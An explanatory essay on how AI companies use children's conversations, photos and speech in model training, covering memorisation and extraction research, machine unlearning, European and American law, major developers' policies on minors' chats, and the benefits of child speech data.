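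Suppose a nine-year-old named Ella owns a talking bear whose maker trains its own language model on customers' conversations. She tells the bear that she keeps her inhaler in her locker at Hillside School.

### From the log to a smaller model

The maker first logs the sentence, and the bear's memory software may also save that Ella has asthma. All three rules still work at this stage because the log includes an account number. The maker can use it to check whether a parent agreed, find the record if the parent wants it deleted, and otherwise erase it on schedule.

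The hard part of deleting data is finding every copy. Information can survive in search indexes, caches and an assistant's memory after a company has removed it elsewhere, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey by Xu, Du and colleagues. Saved memories can be revealing. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had stored about a group of users and found that 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it and 52% contained psychological information.

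Next, the maker filters the logs for useful conversations and strips out details such as names and phone numbers. It can still drop the conversations of every child whose parents have not agreed to training, and this is the last point at which doing so takes almost no effort. It can also drop every account that age-prediction software flags as under 18. Mistakes matter far less here than when the software controls access to a chatbot, because an adult loses nothing if the company leaves their conversations out of training.

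If the maker strips out names and detaches the conversation from Ella's account, its staff are less likely to learn who she is, but the maker may be unable to find the conversation when her father asks for deletion. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) suggests leaving a reasonable interval between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can exercise their rights first. The maker could keep the link to Ella's account during that interval and remove it just before training.

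People may then rate the bear's answers so that the maker can train on the better ones. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of six American developers' policies, reports that Google by default kept Gemini chats for 18 months, but kept chats seen by human reviewers for three years, disconnected from the user's account. A company can still apply a retention limit to such a copy because it needs to know only the copy's date, but it may be unable to fulfill a deletion request, which requires knowing whose chat it is.

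Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The weights contain no separate entry for Ella that the maker could delete. If her father withdraws consent now, he can keep her data out of the next model but not this one. Deleting the log on schedule doesn't change the model either.

Finally, the maker may use the model to train a smaller, cheaper one, a process called distillation. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to match a larger one's probabilities for each next word. The small model memorised 0.07% of the training passages, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size that learned from the text directly. Of 1,955 passages that the large model had memorised and the directly trained one had not, the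 small model memorised only 18. When the small model learned instead from text the large one had written, it memorised 2.7 times as many of these passages.

The distilled model will therefore probably not retain Ella's sentence, but it will retain much of what the first model learned from thousands of children. If another company distills the model, it may never have dealt with a parent. Kurbo's order covered models developed even partly with children's data. An order with similar wording could arguably cover the distilled model, though no court appears to have decided this.

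### How much training text comes back

A model has memorised a passage if it assigns the passage a much higher probability than it would assign to similar text it had never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested for memorisation in OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. They gave it the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a Wikipedia passage and checked whether it produced exactly the next 50. It did for 0.74% of passages from its training data and for almost none written after its training ended.

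A test for memorisation needs a comparison with new text. When the researchers checked only the next ten tokens, the model matched 7.54% of the training passages, but the same test would also have flagged about 1.8% of passages it could not have memorised. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore good guessing. If the bear one day tells another child that "my inhaler is in my locker", Ella's father could not treat that as proof that the maker trained on her conversation.

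Memorised text can also be very hard to extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but estimated that only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. Commercial chatbots have additional safeguards, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues still recovered long passages of books from several of them (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Results varied widely between models and books.

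Books probably exaggerate the danger to a child. Passages from a bestseller appear all over the web, while Ella mentioned her locker once. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how much this matters by putting email addresses and phone numbers into training data between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came just before the address or number:

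| Model | Recovered after 5 repeats | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, same 50 details at each level | 36% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 64% | Not below the 95% reached at 20 repeats |
| Gemma-3-1B | Near zero | Near zero | 62% |

The models rarely reproduced details that appeared only once. The models were small and the tests covered only contact details, so the exact figures may not apply to a large chatbot. But a toy that resends saved facts with each question could repeat a detail many times by itself. If the maker trains on complete logs, Ella's asthma may appear in dozens of records. Removing those repeats before training takes little effort and helps protect her.

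A model trained only to produce the bear's replies, with Ella's words as context, may still memorize personal details she shared. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning can make models better at predicting personal details that appeared only in the input.

A stronger protection is differential privacy, which limits how far any single record can change the model and adds random noise during training. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 tests when they used it, but the models became less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Llama model fell from 79% to 47%, where guessing would score about 33%, and Gemma-2-2B fell from 87% to 74%. The mathematical guarantee applies to each record separately, so it is weaker for a child who appears in 50 records.

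### Can a model forget Ella?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular data on a model without retraining it from scratch. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term only when the result closely matches a model retrained without that data. Many methods called unlearning only teach a model to refuse certain questions or give a different answer.

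Under the stricter definition, a model must also lose the skills it learned from the deleted data. If a speech model learned to recognize six-year-olds' speech only from unlawfully kept recordings, it would be bad at that task after unlearning all of them. Removing one child's recordings would cause almost no measurable change, so Ella's request is harder to check than an order covering every child.

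Standard tests can badly overstate how well a model has unlearned information. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught a small model facts about invented authors, then applied four unlearning methods. Several did very well on the usual measures. But when asked questions designed to get round the unlearning, the model still gave at least part of the answer 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 87.5% with no unlearning. These percentages are rough, because the experiment covered only two authors and the software that judged the answers agreed with human checkers in just seven of ten cases. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of test is too large to dismiss.

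*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) offers auditors another check, which measures how much supposedly forgotten information remains in a model's internal representations. The paper found that models with more of this information were easier to attack. A regulator would need access to the model itself to use this method.

To return to the invented example, suppose the maker fine-tunes its model on 1 June with 200,000 conversations, 30 of them Ella's. If her father asks for deletion on 20 May, the maker removes the 30 and trains on the other 199,970. If he asks on 20 June, it has three options, with costs that are also invented:

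| | Retraining | Unlearning | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker does | Repeats the fine-tuning without Ella's conversations | Adjusts the finished model | Blocks answers that mention Ella or her school |
| What stays in the model | Nothing of Ella's | Possibly most of it | All of it |
| What the maker must keep | The other 199,970 conversations | Ella's conversations, until it has tested the result | A list of the details it is hiding |
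| Cost | $40,000 | $500 | Almost nothing |

Only retraining does what Ella's father probably thinks he is asking for. If 20 parents a month made such requests, retraining for each one would cost $800,000 a month. Retraining once a quarter would handle 60 requests for $40,000, or about $670 each, but Ella's conversations could stay in use for another three months. A filter takes effect at once, so it is worth adding in the meantime. These costs apply only if the maker kept a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. If the conversations went into the original training of a large model, repeating that training could cost many millions.

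Under a 90-day retention limit, a maker cannot repeat June's training in October because it has already deleted the conversations. It could instead train a replacement on newer conversations and retire the old model. A fixed retirement date for each model would limit how long the maker keeps the weights, as a retention limit does for recordings, but the COPPA Rule does not require a retirement date.

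### What Europe does about an unlawfully trained model

In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether a model trained on personal data still contains that data, and what follows if the training was unlawful. The Board replied in Opinion 28/2024 that the answer to the first question depends on the model. A regulator may treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's training data, either directly from the model or through queries, is insignificant. The regulator must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

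Under this test, making the 100,000 attempts in the *Da Vinci Code* experiment might be unreasonable for a curious parent but not for a criminal with a computer. The EDPB adds that passing tests against known attacks proves resistance only to those attacks. A model that imitates a particular child's voice could never count as anonymous, because it is designed to reproduce something about that child.

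The consequences of unlawful training depend on who uses the model and what remains in it:

- If the same company uses a model that still contains personal data, the regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
- If another company uses such a model, it should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a violation.
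- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, so the unlawful training does not taint its later use.

The second point matters to toymakers because most of them rely on someone else's model. A toymaker would find it hard to ignore a public ruling against its supplier, but such rulings are rare, and the Rome court cancelled Italy's decision on ChatGPT.

The third point seems to let a company train on children's conversations without a legal basis, make sure the model cannot repeat them, and go on selling it. However, regulators can still punish the original training by fining the company or ordering it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. They must consider whether this is proportionate, and may accept retraining instead.

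The American deletion orders are instead meant to deny a company the benefit of breaking the law, whether or not anyone can get a child's words out of the model. This approach suits children's data better, because a company that trains on a million conversations mainly gains a more capable model, which may never repeat any of them.

### What the large developers say about minors' chats

King and colleagues read the six developers' policies as of May 2025 and included a change that Anthropic announced that August. Companies revise these policies often, so some entries may be out of date.

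| Developer | Minimum age | Minors' chats in training | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | 13, though the study is inconsistent | Policy silent | Some indefinitely |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 18, without an age check | Minors not allowed | Five years, or 30 days if the user opts out of training |
| Google (Gemini) | Under 13 allowed since May 2025 | Ages 13 to 18 only if they opt in | 18 months by default, three years if reviewed |
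| Meta (Meta AI) | 13 | Policy silent | Some indefinitely |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Under 18 allowed | Excludes signed-in users under 18 | Not indefinitely |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 13 | Policy silent | Some indefinitely |

All six companies appeared to train on adults' chats by default. The study's best-known finding is that four of them also appeared to train on children's chats, but for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI this is inferred from the companies' silence on the subject. The inference is fair for OpenAI, which told Italy's regulator that teenagers could opt out of training like anyone else. Google, the fourth, asked teenagers for permission first, which is a much better practice than the finding suggests.

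Microsoft's exclusion misses a 14-year-old who uses Copilot without signing in or who gave a false birth date, because that user looks like an adult. Anthropic's ban on minors has a similar gap. Both companies could narrow these gaps without verifying users' ages. For example, they could leave conversations that mention fourth-grade homework out of training, even if some came from parents or teachers.

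The developers generally excluded business customers' conversations from training unless the customer agreed. They could evidently build good models without that data, so they would struggle to argue that they need to train on teenagers' conversations by default. King and colleagues recommend that developers never opt children in to training automatically. American law does not require this for a 15-year-old, who is too old to be covered by COPPA.

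### Children who never used the product

A company can also train a model on photos of children who have never used its product. In June 2024, Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children in a tiny part of LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to about 5.85 billion captioned web images, which developers have used to train image generators. Some captions or web addresses gave the child's name. The next month, the organisation reported finding 190 photos of Australian children. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, agreed to remove the links that Human Rights Watch had found. Removing them stops new users from downloading the photos through the dataset, but it doesn't change models already trained on them.

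COPPA offers little help here because it covers information that companies collect from children, not photos of children that a relative posts on a blog. The GDPR and Brazil's data protection law cover such photos no matter who posts them. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train generative AI, partly because of the risk to children, and set a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about US$9,000) for noncompliance. Like Italy's block on ChatGPT, the order led to changes within weeks. The authority lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to give people better information and a simpler way to object. Accounts belonging to under-18s stayed out of the training.

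In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in Germany, refused a consumer association's urgent request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court took the preliminary view that Meta could rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and users had a chance to object beforehand. The same argument had failed in an earlier case about children's contact details on Instagram, but in that case Meta was publishing the details to strangers.

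Training data that leaves out children's accounts will still include children, because parents post photos of their children's birthdays. A parent who objects can keep those posts out, but a child cannot easily object to a photo she doesn't know about. A company could use software to find and remove pictures that appear to show children. It would lose some family photos, but it would not have to identify anyone.

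### Do children gain if companies train on their speech?

The case for training on children's data is strongest in speech recognition, where a reading tutor that mishears a child may mark her wrong for a word she read correctly. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a system with an error rate of 12% for adults' words and 18% for words spoken by children aged three to five. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) also found much higher error rates for children than for the adults talking with them, and higher still for children with more severe signs of autism. If companies avoid children's data altogether, the children whose speech is already hardest to recognize will probably lose the most.

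Speech models make considerably fewer errors with children when they are trained on children's speech. *KIRA* (2026), a project to build a reading test for children, tried seven models on MyST, a public collection of children's speech. OpenAI's Whisper-Large-v3 had an error rate of 38%. Fine-tuning on children's speech lowered the best model's error rate from 13.9% to 8.8%.

That result also weakens the argument for keeping customers' recordings, since the project used a public dataset instead. Amazon could have paid families to record their children for a fixed period, with a clear explanation and a deletion date. Parents who volunteer for a study understand what they are agreeing to far better than parents who click through a toy's set-up screens.

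Such datasets have limits. *KIRA* found that a model with nearly twice as many parameters did barely better after fine-tuning, and took this as a sign that more data was needed rather than a larger model. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026), fine-tuning cut the error rate on one collection of Dutch children's speech to about 5%, but the best model's error rate on another was still 70%. Recordings of a few thousand volunteers reading aloud in quiet rooms will not be enough to train a toy to understand a four-year-old shouting over the television. Researchers would have to recruit deliberately for such hard cases, which costs more than collecting whatever customers say.

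Synthetic data can fill some gaps in the training data. A language model can generate thousands of questions that a seven-year-old might ask about dinosaurs, without a company collecting them from real children. Speech is harder, because software must learn from real children to imitate their pronunciation convincingly. If it learned from recordings the company had no right to keep, a model trained on the synthetic speech still benefits from those recordings and may also pick up a few memorised details from them.

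The case for using children's conversations is much weaker for ordinary chatbot text. A chatbot doesn't mishear a typed question, and teachers can write good examples of how to answer a child. Children also reveal the most about their families and health in this text. A toymaker could reasonably train its speech recognition on recordings of paid volunteers, train its chatbot on invented questions, and use Ella's conversations only if her parents have specifically agreed.
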